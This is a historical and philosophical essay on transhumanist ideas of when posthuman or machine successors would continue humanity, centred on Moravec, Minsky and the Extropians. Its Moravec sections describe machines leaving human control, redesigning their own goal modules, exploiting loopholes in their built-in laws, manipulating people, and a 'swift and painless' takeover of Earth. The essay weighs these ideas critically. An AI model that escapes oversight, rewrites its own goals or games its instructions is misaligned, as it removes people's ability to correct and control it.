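# Transhumanist origins of the idea that shared values make posthuman successors ours

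## What could make a successor a continuation of humanity

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing, death and limited intelligence. Transhumanists have often written about improving living people and also about the beings that might come after them, such as descendants with redesigned genes, minds running on computers, or machines with no human parents. Such a being is a successor if it takes over the role of shaping the future from present humans, and a posthuman if its capacities far exceed theirs, whether it began as a human or as an artefact. From the late 1980s, several transhumanists held that a posthuman successor could still be ours, a later stage of humanity, so long as it shared human values. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea and still argue over it.

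Suppose that someday no biological humans remain, but intelligent beings of some kind still exist. Under what conditions would humanity have continued rather than ended?

### Criteria for calling a successor ours

The most familiar answer is the lineage criterion, under which successors are ours if they descend from us biologically. People trace families this way and biologists trace species this way, without having to judge a descendant's mind or morals. The criterion is less convincing over long stretches of time. In *Transhumanism* (1957), the biologist Julian Huxley remarked that humans differ as radically from the single-celled animals of a billion years ago as those animals did from a fragment of stone. We descend from those cells in an unbroken line, yet hardly anyone would say that their way of being has continued in us.

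By the value criterion, successors are ours if they care about what we care about, or about what we would care about on reflection. The criterion includes reflection because human values change. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal doubted that an educated Athenian would find modern civilisation a worthy culmination of his efforts. Bernal reasoned that getting what we want alters us, and "becoming different we desire something new". Later writers call this gradual change value drift. If the criterion required successors to share the wants people happen to have now, the same test applied in ancient Athens would exclude modern humans. A looser version, which allows any change that people would approve on reflection, would still include them, but nobody can observe what humanity would approve on reflection.

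It also matters which values a successor shares. In 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel listed what he would like future machines to care about, and Jamais Cascio reprinted the list in *Good Ancestors... But Who Are Our Descendants?* (2007). Goertzel's list was diversity, life of every kind, the generation of new patterns, the preservation of existing structures, the happiness of other intelligent or living systems, and, last, the happiness and continued existence of humans. A machine could hold the first five values without the sixth, and so share most of Goertzel's general values but have no special reason to keep humans in existence.

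Under the capacity criterion, successors are ours if they have the capacities thought to matter in us, such as reason, creativity or consciousness. Transhumanists commonly use a test of this kind for moral status. Max More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that they give similar status to beings with similar sapience, sentience and personhood, whether those beings are humans, animals, machines or aliens. But a being can have this status without being a continuation of humanity. If humanity died out and intelligent aliens later settled the Earth, they would deserve the consideration we give to persons, but humanity would still be extinct.

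Finally, a successor might have psychological continuity with particular people by remembering their lives, keeping their characters and continuing their plans. Ordinary children do not meet this standard, but an upload, which is a person's mind copied from the brain and run on a computer, might. Most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as a belief or a desire is defined by its causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour. On this theory, any system with the right causal organisation has the same mental states, whatever it is made of. More's example is a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with synthetic parts that do the same work; the same mind and personality might persist throughout.

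Uploading poses the problem for one person at a time, while the Singularity would pose it for everyone at once. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the further future unpredictable to us. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the idea to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, in which he and John von Neumann discussed accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He argued that a machine that surpassed humans in all intellectual activities, including designing machines, could design a better machine than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that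 the human era would end shortly afterwards. If Good's mechanism works quickly, people may have little time to correct a successor they turn out not to want.

### Four test cases

Four imagined successors help distinguish the criteria. Case A consists of biological descendants whose values we would abhor, such as cruelty for its own sake. Case B is a society of uploads of people now living. Case C consists of machines that were never human but grew up in human culture. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of such machines as humanity's children, and participants at a workshop Cascio attended came to see AI as a parallel line of descendants. Case D is a highly capable machine with an arbitrary goal, such as making as many copies of one small object as possible.

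| Case | Lineage | Value | Capacity | Psychological continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: descendants with abhorrent values | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| B: uploads of living people | Fails | Passes at first | Passes if uploads are conscious | Passes if the copying is faithful |
| C: machines raised in human culture | Fails | Depends on what they absorb | Passes on reason; consciousness uncertain | Fails |
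| D: capable machine, arbitrary goal | Fails | Fails | Passes on reason; consciousness uncertain | Fails |

The abhorrent descendants are a problem for anyone who relies on lineage alone, as the copy-making machine is for anyone who relies on reasoning power alone. Uploads are harder to classify because they inherit no genes but come from human brains, and denying all kinship seems pedantic. If "descent" meant any origin in human beings, uploads would qualify, but so would the machines in cases C and D and anything else humans make.

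The entry on values for uploads holds only at the moment of copying. Bernal expected even skilful changes to the body to affect the mind in far-reaching ways that nobody could predict at the time. An upload would have lost its body entirely, and it might later edit itself.

### Survival, sufficiency and the objective good

Discussions of uploading often confuse the survival of a person with the continuation of the species. Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher, argues that uploading will not preserve personal identity. In an abstract that The New Atlantis quotes, he objects that hopes for such a transfer treat the mind as separable from matter, a dualist view that contradicts materialism. More's answer to the charge of dualism is that, for a functionalist, a mind must always have some physical embodiment but doesn't need one particular kind. That answer seems right, but it leaves open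 whether the upload is the same person or a new person with the old one's memories. The doubt is greater if a technician makes two uploads from one brain, since each would have an equal claim to be the original.

Whether individuals survive uploading matters less for the species, since humanity has continued even though every past generation has died. If Hopkins is right, nobody survives by uploading, but a society of uploads with human memories, languages and quarrels might still continue humanity. Conversely, a few people might live on as uploads for a million years after everything else human had disappeared.

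Shared values can also be treated as either necessary or sufficient for a successor to be a continuation of humanity. If they are necessary, no successor without them qualifies. That rules out the abhorrent descendants and the copy-making machine, but it doesn't settle the status of machines raised in human culture, which might share our values and still lack something else that matters. If shared values are sufficient, any successor with them is ours, including some odd cases, such as an unconscious machine that faithfully promoted everything we care about with no one left to enjoy the results, or a civilisation of aliens who had arrived at our values by themselves. Requiring consciousness and some origin in human culture as well as shared values avoids both results, but makes the theory less simple. Neither claim implies that an intelligent successor will have our values. That is a prediction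 about minds, and one can accept the value criterion while expecting most possible machines to fail it.

The remaining distinction is between a successor that shares our values and one that serves an objective good we do not yet know. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. If it is correct, human values could be mistaken, and a more intelligent being might discover the mistake. It would then do what is truly best while caring about things that strike us as pointless or repellent. A realist could welcome that successor even though it fails the value criterion, but someone who wants the future to go well by human standards could not. Goertzel openly uses a human standard. His list, as Cascio gives it, consists of values that he holds and would like machines to hold too, and he mentions his attachment to his own species. Huxley leaned towards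 an objective standard and wrote of a "cosmic duty" to realise the possibilities latent in the world, with humanity as its agent. On that view, humanity might perform the duty badly and another agent might perform it better.

The phrase "or would on reflection" brings the two standards closer together. If careful reflection leads human beings to the moral truth, then a successor that serves the truth also serves what we would want on reflection. The standards still differ if people would reach different conclusions on reflection, or if no one would reach the truth.

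### Bernal, Huxley and Ettinger

As early as 1929, Bernal described successors without human bodies. His scenario starts with a physiologist whose body is beyond repair and who must give up either the body or life. Surgeons keep the brain alive in a rigid cylinder, feed it fresh blood and wire it to artificial senses and limbs. Electrical links later join several brains into a compound mind that outlives its members, and synthetic parts replace brain cells, which Bernal thought would not break the continuity of consciousness. Eventually the biological line dies out, and a new life replaces it that keeps "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". Bernal does not count this as humanity's failure, but he is less clear about what the spirit consists of. He expected the sexual instincts to change beyond recognition, feeling to come under conscious control and happiness to stop being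 the aim of life. He called daring and experiment the essential quality of life, which puts him nearer to the capacity criterion than to the value criterion. Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He thought it might divide the species, with a scientific minority of perhaps a tenth transforming itself while the rest lived on in a "human zoo" too well managed for them to notice. A newspaper notice of December 1929, *The Man of the Future*, described the same prospect largely as the loss of the body, most present desires and separate individuality. A later commentary, *New Man*, objects that the brain evolved together with the body and that fever shows how the body affects thought, so Bernal's boxed brains would probably think worse than ordinary people and might well go insane. If so, the spirit depends on the body more than Bernal allowed.

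Huxley's essay proposed much milder means. Bostrom treats it as apparently the first use of the word "transhumanism", though Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* also credits an earlier writer, W. D. Lighthall. Huxley looked to education, better surroundings, population policy and techniques of spiritual development to bring out powers that most people never use, and he summed up the creed as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In the next paragraph he foresaw an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's. Ingrid Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025) explains that Huxley tried to unite a humanist belief in some core essence or potential with an evolutionary view of humans as a work in progress. If the potential was always there, even an enormous change fulfils humanity rather than replacing it. Robert Ettinger's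 *Man into Superman* (1972) described a more personal kind of continuity. Ettinger had started the cryonics movement, whose members arrange to have their bodies frozen after clinical death in the hope that later technology will revive them. In a passage quoted in Netgain Research's *Robert Ettinger* (2023), he saw a "discontinuity in history" between mortal humanity and immortal transhumanity, but he expected people of his own generation to be able to cross it. Kirkus Reviews noted that his supermen might have a bloodhound's nose and an eagle's eyes. Psychological continuity is what makes these creatures ours, but Ettinger put even that in doubt. According to Winston Duke's review in *Reason*, he thought human instincts and motives were accidental and mutually inconsistent, and took this as a reason to re-engineer them, so a revived person might soon want different things.

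More, who published his own definition of transhumanism in 1990, did not rely on Huxley's idea of a human essence. He sees human nature as one point on an evolutionary path, with no claim on our allegiance. People who use technology to go far enough along that path become posthuman, "no longer accurately described as human". Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* draws the contrast explicitly, objecting that Huxley "single-tracked the future" by having man remain man. This overstates the distance a little, given what Huxley wrote about Peking man. More relies on technology where Huxley relied mainly on education and social reform, but both expected a very large change. They disagree about whether people would still be human after it. Huxley thought they would be, and that they would finally fulfil their human potential. More's posthumans would no longer be human, so if they are to count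 as ours, something other than a common human nature has to connect them to us.

The Extropians were the transhumanists who gathered around More, the Extropy Institute, and *Extropy*, the magazine he and Tom Bell launched in 1988. They looked for that connection mainly in people who would remake themselves. Singularitarians, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word in 2000, were people working to bring the Singularity about, and for them the successor was more likely to be a machine. Alignment researchers study how to give AI systems goals that their makers, or humanity at large, would endorse, and they are trying to prevent the machine in case D.

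## 1988 to 1998: Moravec's machines as children of human culture

Hans Moravec, whose machines are the basis of case C, ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots would match human beings within a century and then replace them, and he argued that people should think of these robots as their offspring. He repeated the argument over the next ten years in articles, talks and a second book, *Robot* (1998). The Extropian Hal Finney later borrowed the phrase "mind children".

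### The argument from cultural inheritance

Moravec's argument is about what one generation passes on to the next. In *After Life* (1989), which he adapted from the book, he first describes DNA as a tape holding about a billion bits of information that took at least three billion years to evolve. Evolution eventually produced nervous systems that can learn, which let animals store new information without growing a new body. Animals that teach by example, and people who talk, pass on some of what they have learned. People store still more of it outside their heads, in writing, print and computers.

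Human beings therefore have two kinds of heredity, and Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, judges that the cultural kind already contains far more information than the biological kind. Culture still needs living people to maintain it. But machines do more of that work each year, and in *Mind Children* Moravec predicts a time when they will do all of it, including building and improving their own successors. He calls this a "genetic takeover" and describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In steps, the argument runs as follows:

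1. People inherit both genes and culture.
2. Culture is already the larger part of the inheritance, and it changes much faster than genes do.
3. Culture needs an intelligent carrier, but the carrier need not be biological.
4. Machines will become intelligent enough to carry it without human help.
5. Those machines will have inherited most of what makes us what we are, so they are our descendants.

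The fourth step rests on a forecast of computing power. Moravec compared the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, with computer programs that detect edges and motion. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and a program needs at least a hundred instructions to compute each result, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and a hundred thousand times its volume. Moravec chose ten thousand as a compromise between these ratios and multiplied to get ten trillion instructions a second. Computing had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a personal computer to reach that figure in about forty years. In the preface to *Robot* (1998), he again predicted that a thousand-dollar machine would have humanlike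 competence in forty years. His calculation covers only processing power and gives no evidence about what a machine with that much power would want.

The last step of Moravec's argument is the weakest, because he compares the two inheritances by how much information they contain, which is a poor guide to their importance. A library holds more information than any of its readers but doesn't care, as they do, whether the books survive. Much of what people care about depends on instincts they owe to their genes, such as attachment to children or fear of pain. A machine could inherit all of human culture without any of the motives that led people to create it. Moravec also replaces biological descent with cultural descent, which is still a kind of lineage and so, like biological descent, can include abhorrent descendants.

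### Transmigration and pattern identity

Moravec wrote in *After Life* that long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering could not close the gap between humans and these machines, because improved humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures, and would still think with neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He instead proposed moving the mind out of the brain, which he called transmigration.

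The patient stays awake throughout the operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models the layer's behaviour. The program runs on a computer beside the patient and receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly. The patient then presses a button that lets the program stand in for the layer. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. The surgeon connects the computer to a new body, and the old body dies.

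The button is weak evidence that the patient has survived. An accurate simulation would send the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue it replaced, so the patient would say that nothing feels different whether or not some part of the experience had gone.

Moravec's main defence is a theory of what a person is, which he had set out in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986). He rejects body identity, the view that a person is the material of a particular human body and survives only as long as that material continues. He defends pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He tests the two views on an imaginary matter transmitter, which takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, where another machine builds a duplicate from local atoms. The transmitter kills the traveller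 if body identity is true, but transports them if pattern identity is true.

Two receivers would produce two duplicates, and Moravec accepts that both would be the traveller. He compares them to a sentence printed in thousands of copies of a book, which is still one sentence. But people are processes as well as patterns, so the duplicates diverge as soon as they start to live. He says that nothing would be lost if someone destroyed one of them immediately, but that destroying one after a year of separate life would be the murder of a unique human being.

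The problem of two uploads from one brain returns here. By Moravec's account, the duplicates are two different people after a year, and two different people cannot both be identical to a third. He could say that survival comes in degrees and doesn't require strict identity, and his remark that a slightly outdated backup would save "most of you" suggests he leaned that way. A later critique, *Pattern Identity*, asks what evidence there is that anyone could carry out an upload. Moravec's theory provides none. It implies that a perfect copy of a person would be that person, but engineers would have to find out whether perfect copies are possible.

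### People who become machines and machines that inherit from people

Uploading would preserve particular people, but the argument from cultural inheritance would hold even if nobody ever uploaded. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec first describes machines expanding into space while biological humans stay on Earth, which becomes something like a nature preserve. He then asks whether any individual might join the machines. People who become machines belong to case B, and machines that inherit from people belong to case C. Someone can accept robots as heirs while thinking that uploading kills the patient, or hope to upload while regarding the robots as strangers.

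People can easily confuse uploading their minds with creating mind children. Uploading might keep them alive, but it would not give them children. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with an example of this confusion, a Silicon Valley dinner whose host, as one guest paraphrased him, called those present the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, since they could upload their minds instead.

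Moravec wrote in the abstracts of *The Universal Robot* and his 1994 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new. Today's advocates of a "worthy successor" use the same phrase. The only criterion for worthiness in Moravec's abstracts is capacity, since the successor arrives once robots can learn like mammals, model the world like primates and reason like humans.

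The two routes eventually converge. In *After Life*, newly uploaded people run their minds a thousand times faster, get bored, and edit out the boredom. They then need larger memories, and begin to exchange memories and skills until most of what each remembers happened to somebody else. *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997) describes an upload that has to compete with artificial minds and replaces its mental processes one by one with programs it buys from them. The resulting mind "would be hardly human: it will have become an AI". Under pattern identity, a person might therefore survive uploading but not the centuries afterwards, because by then the pattern will have changed.

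### How values would pass to the machines

Shared goals might still connect the machines to us even if bodies, memories and personalities all disappear. In 1991 Moravec described intelligent machines as sharing our goals and "being shaped by our values". In his 1994 talk he explained how this might happen. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2040. The first would follow fixed programs. The second would try different ways of doing each step of a task, and separate programs called conditioning modules would make each action more or less likely in future, depending on how it turned out. One module might discourage collisions, another might reward speed, and a third might respond when the owner said "good" or "bad". Together the modules would determine what the robot liked and disliked.

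In *After Life* Moravec had also imagined a robot that keeps a model of other people's states of mind. A module that sent a trouble signal whenever the model showed distress would train the robot to behave kindly. He gave a similar account of love in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, where he told Dike Blair that a robot would have grounds to call itself loving if it could estimate what made its owner happy and adjusted its behaviour to make the owner happier.

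Moravec thought that by about 2050 fully automated companies would run the economy, and corporate taxes would pay every human a pension from birth. These companies would have the same divided design as the robots. Powerful reasoning modules would make plans, while much simpler conditioning modules, or sets of axioms, would determine the company's goals. People could therefore write the law directly into a company's motives. Moravec imagined an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. This version might include all of corporate law, with provisions on human rights and monopolies and weights for resolving conflicts among them. Such companies would have no desire to cheat, but they might interpret the laws creatively, so people would need to tune the wording for a while. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding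 companies act together against any rogue.

People would also keep some power from outside. Only humans would vote, so they would control taxes and legislation, and companies would need human customers to earn the money to pay their taxes. Different communities would want different things, and Moravec expected their choices to steer the evolution of robots, because a company that pleased nobody would go out of business.

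Moravec accepted that accident or malice could produce a rogue machine with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. In his designs, the goals are a separate component that people have to get right. But most of the goals he proposed suit a reliable servant, who can work for people without sharing their values. For example, people generally value their freedom, but Moravec wanted machines that would enjoy having none. He foresaw few qualms about keeping even superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". The module that reacts to distress comes closer to a shared value, since it gives the robot its own reason to avoid causing suffering.

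Customers may also be worse at steering the machines than he hoped. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), an earlier and longer version of the talk, Moravec predicted that companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology to sell things, and would manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". The companies would then shape the tastes that were supposed to guide them, and they could presumably influence voters in the same way. In *Superhumanism* (1995), the science fiction writer Charles Platt reports an interview with Moravec for *Wired* in which he suggested that the companies would look for loopholes in their instructions and that the arrangement seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied. He said that everything would depend on how people made the machines and wrote their laws, and he called that work the most important thing humanity would ever do.

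### Machines that leave human control

In the last part of the 1994 talk, some of the machines escape this arrangement. Companies move their research into space, where energy is cheap and taxes are low. When a parent company fails, its space division carries on unsupervised. Under Moravec's scheme, people who want to exceed human limits must also leave. They may become machines, but only if they give up their legal standing as humans, including the vote and the right to live on Earth. He calls both groups "Exes".

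Hardly any of the earlier mechanisms would work on Exes. No humans vote on their laws or buy their products. Ex-companies still contain the laws that people built into them, but Moravec says those laws will rarely apply and will "diminish in significance" as the machines redesign themselves. Ex-humans were never subject to such laws. An Ex that can redesign the rest of its mind can presumably redesign its conditioning modules too.

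Moravec therefore looks for other reasons why Exes might behave well. Even a superintelligent being cannot foresee all the effects of changing itself, so it has a reason to keep principles that have worked in the past, and he expects ex-companies to retain much of corporate law and ex-humans to stay decent. Exes would also have reason to protect their reputations. A human can maintain about two hundred personal relationships, but an Ex could remember how billions of others had behaved, so cheats would struggle to find partners. Moravec also imagines that each Ex will have a constitution, a short set of principles that it almost never alters while it redesigns everything else. Constitutions that help their owners survive and multiply will become common over time.

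Exes would have good reasons to deal honestly with each other under these conditions, but reputation does little to protect anyone who has nothing to trade. Moravec expects that neighbours will probably eat an entity that falls behind and reuse its matter and useful thoughts. He adds that this may routinely happen to humans who stay on Earth too long before becoming Exes. Natural selection would preserve whatever in an Ex's constitution helped it to spread, which might include very little that people care about. The first Exes could satisfy the value criterion while their distant successors failed it, because their values had drifted in a way that no one intended and no human could correct.

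By 1997 Moravec no longer expected the robots guarding Earth to be able to protect it. *The Senses Have no Future* describes a wave of computing machinery, spreading outwards at almost the speed of light, against which these robots would be helpless. The minds within it have concerns as remote from ours as ours are from those of bacteria. Moravec offers the consolation that these minds will occasionally take an interest in the past and simulate human history many times over. The simulated people might well have lives worth living, but a mind can reconstruct a civilisation in detail without sharing its values, as historians do when they study societies that practised human sacrifice.

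A year later, in *Robot*, Moravec made his most direct claim about shared values. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes his sentence that intelligent machines will grow from us, "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", and that we can view them as children of our minds. The publisher's synopsis, which Blackwell's reproduces, quotes the same words. In his 1991 account, our values only shaped the machines, but now the machines would hold those values themselves. The change matters because a thing can be shaped by human values without having any, as a prison lock is. The new wording suits the early robots, which people would train and sell, but it is hard to reconcile with the minds he had described in 1997.

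### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, reached much the same conclusion in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), starting from the limits of the human body. He noted that medicine had raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which stayed near 115 years. Memory was limited too. Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments and found that people retain no more than about two bits a second, so someone who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store roughly three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to replace their failing organs, then add to their brains, and finally replace their brains with machinery built atom by atom. Because people would by then have made themselves into machines, he saw little sense in asking whether "they" would replace "us", and he preferred Moravec's phrase, "mind-children".

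Minsky's reasoning supports case B much better than case C. If I replace my brain piece by piece, I have some grounds for calling the result me. They do not apply to a machine that engineers build from scratch and that thinks a million times faster than I do, though Minsky uses the same word for both. He does ask what the new minds should know, how many of them people should make, and "who should decide their attributes", and he thinks no popular system of ethics can answer these questions.

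When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He found the majority's attitude worrying. This disagreement is a serious problem for the claim that mind-children will share "our" values, since designers who gave them the scientists' wishes would be ignoring what most of the audience wanted. Minsky's article ends by assuring readers that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

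### Leithauser, Weizenbaum and Moravec's replies

Reviewing *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser (1989) found the book thought-provoking on every page but criticized a sleight of hand. Moravec first puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as labels for a robot's success and trouble signals, then drops the quotation marks and writes as though robots and people had the same feelings. Leithauser thought most experts would probably agree that the mind is a kind of machine, but he wanted Moravec to argue the point. This matters to Moravec's whole scheme, because a successor whose pain is only a number that makes an action less likely might carry on human culture without experiencing any of it.

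Leithauser also objected that mortality may shape human life so thoroughly that a deathless being would not be human, in which case "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". For example, he thought we can respond to *Gilgamesh* or *Hamlet* so long after they were written because we share their authors' uncertainty and helplessness in the face of death. He thought immortals would make extraordinary art of their own, but much of what we revere would mean less to them.

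This is a better objection to uploading than the usual doubts about copies, because it concerns what happens to the copy's values afterwards, even if the copy is faithful. But I think it falls short of proving extinction. Grief and courage would change a great deal if nobody had to die, but curiosity and friendship might change much less. Moravec's uploads could also still die if they lost every backup. When Platt asked about the future of human life, Moravec showed little wish to preserve it as it is. He asked whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and promised more interesting stories, which would not reassure someone who loves the present ones.

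Other critics were much harsher. According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" of Moravec's ideas. Platt doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons, but the obvious worry is that readers who learn to welcome the replacement of people by superior beings will more easily accept the people's disappearance. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since he did not propose harming anyone and wanted to give everyone a pension. It has more force as a criticism of his calm about the outcome. He told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long once the machines in space took an interest in Earth, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

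In his defense, Moravec told Platt that the market would leave people free to choose. They would buy a robot that cleans, then one that learns, and later one that talks and seems to understand them. But buying a cleaning robot is not a choice to end human control, and people who buy nothing will live with the same consequences. Moravec also compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, because he thought progress happens to people much as evolution does. If so, their choices have little effect, and it is hard to see why writing the machines' laws should be the most important thing humanity ever does.

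Moravec's last reply was that there would be no demise. The robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But children have human bodies and instincts as well as a human education, so they have much in common with their parents before anyone teaches them anything. The robots would have only the education. Their designers would have to supply everything else, and the robots could later remove it.

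## 1988 to 2003: The Extropians on persons, posthumans and descendants

Moravec wrote mainly about machines that people would build and then lose control of. The Extropians started instead with people who would rebuild themselves, though they admired Moravec, and Max More put *Mind Children* among the first ten books he recommended to newcomers. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the first issue of *Extropy* had a print run of fifty copies, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The Extropy Institute opened an email list in 1991 and held its first conference in 1994. The Observer (1995) described the group as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Goertzel says most of them wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely.

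Members of the list argued about topics ranging from cryonics to free markets, and they kept returning to the question of what makes someone the same person over time. In *Identity, copies, and survival*, More asked whether anyone knew how often they had discussed it since 1991.

### Four versions of the Extropian Principles

More set out the group's shared attitudes in a short manifesto, which he first published in 1990 and revised for more than a decade. Tom Bell had coined the word "extropy" as a loose opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (1992), More's aims included "personal power", an unlimited lifespan and "infinite existence". By version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (1996), he had replaced personal power with effectiveness and infinite existence with "advancing without end". The lifespan he hoped for became "indefinite"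 in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) and "open-ended" in *Principles of Extropy* (2003).

More also rewrote his definition of extropy and his account of where humans stand:

| Version | Extropy | Humans and posthumans |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | "A measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth" | Posthumans are "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity" |
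| 1998 | "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement" | Humanity is "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" |
| 2003 | The "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement" of a living or organisational system | "Humans as we currently exist can be seen as a transitional stage" |

Criticism from the list prompted some of these changes. In July 1996 Lyle Burkhead asked in what units anyone could measure extropy, and why people should want more experience or diversity for its own sake. Max More replied in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that he had not meant extropy as a technical term. He agreed that "experience" was too vague, and suggested defining extropy as the extent of "a person's or a culture's" intelligence, vitality and so on, which meant that a whole culture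 could now have extropy too. In 1998 he widened the definition to any system, and in 2003 he wrote of overcoming limits "as individuals, as organizations, and as a species". By then he warned readers that extropy was only a metaphor for whatever helps us to flourish.

All three definitions mainly list capacities and leave almost entirely open what a being with them would want. The copy-making machine of case D could be intelligent, orderly, vigorous and driven to improve itself, and so have a great deal of extropy. In 1996 the word "diversity" might have counted against it. More told Burkhead that diversity was a quality of societies, and a machine that turned everything into copies of one small object would leave none. He dropped diversity from the definition in 1998, although he still praised it in his remarks on open societies.

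In 1996 More wrote that people become transhuman only when they have fully integrated the Extropian values into their lives, and that they would then be ready to turn themselves into posthumans. The first posthumans would therefore be Extropians who had already practised these values for years. But a machine built from scratch would have no such history, and neither would a person who became posthuman simply by buying the technology.

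A small change in More's wording affects whether those values are supposed to last. In 1996 he called science and technology indispensable to the "evolution and achievement" of our noblest values. In 1998 he called them indispensable to achieving those values and to "our further evolution", and in 2003 he changed the phrase to "humanity's further evolution". Read literally, in the 1996 version the values evolve, while in the later versions people evolve and aim to achieve the values. He may have changed the wording only for style.

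Biology has a minor place here, mostly as an obstacle. The 1992 version called for using technology to overcome limits from our biological heritage and environment. By 1996 More had added culture to the list. In 2003 he softened the sentence to say that technology should overcome only "harmful, confining qualities" with these origins. He never suggested that posthumans would be ours because they had human ancestors.

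It is less clear whose values the posthumans would keep. More wrote in 1998 that he was not offering the Principles as absolute truths or universal values, so posthumans who followed them would carry on the ideals of a few thousand people. Even those people disagreed about the wording. In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a list member who wanted to get into space urged the others to reread the older text, saying it was easy to chant and had enough "GRIT".

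### More's theory of the self

In *From Human to Posthuman*, More wrote that posthumans would have changed so much physically that nobody could usefully classify them with *Homo sapiens*. They might also have different motives from ours, or at least be able to change their motives, for example by controlling their moods or sexual orientation. But if people can replace both their bodies and their motives, it is hard to see what makes the posthuman the same person as the original human.

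More had given his answer in *The Diachronic Self*, his 1995 doctoral dissertation, which he later posted on his blog. In the *Abstract* (2014) he says he is filling out the account of personal identity in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit, a British philosopher, denied that a person is a soul or any other entity beyond a body and a stream of psychological states. In his view, survival consists of two relations between earlier and later states. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A man of ninety may have hardly any direct links to the boy he was at five, but he is continuous with that boy if the links from each day to the next were strong.

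More accepted this framework but thought Parfit had said too little about which links matter most. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), he compares eight kinds (memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects) and ranks memory lowest. Suppose a timid man with no interest in politics wakes up with Winston Churchill's memories. He can recall giving the wartime speeches, but he interprets them according to his own character. More thinks very little of Churchill has survived in him. Conversely, someone who lost every memory in an accident but kept the same values, projects and temperament would be easy to recognise as the same person.

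More ranks values and projects highest because they shape the rest, influencing which desires people act on, which skills they learn and what they plan to do. He takes his definition of a value from the philosopher Stephen White, who imagines a pill that lets people add, remove, strengthen or weaken any desire they do not hold merely as a means to something else. People would have to decide what to change by consulting their other desires. An alcoholic might want a drink more than anything, but that desire conflicts with wanting health, a job and a happy marriage, so he would remove it. A person's values are the desires that would survive this process and that both support and draw support from many others. They include commitments, such as an artist's determination to keep his integrity whatever he may want later. White let commitments override all other desires, but More thinks people can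 reasonably revise even commitments. A project is a long-running plan for acting on values.

The ranking allows for large changes on the surface. More imagines a CIA analyst who leaves his job to lobby for changes in schools. He dresses better, travels more and does different work. But he took both jobs because he feared for his ideal of American society, and he switched when he decided that schools were a better place to defend it. More would say the analyst and the lobbyist remain closely connected.

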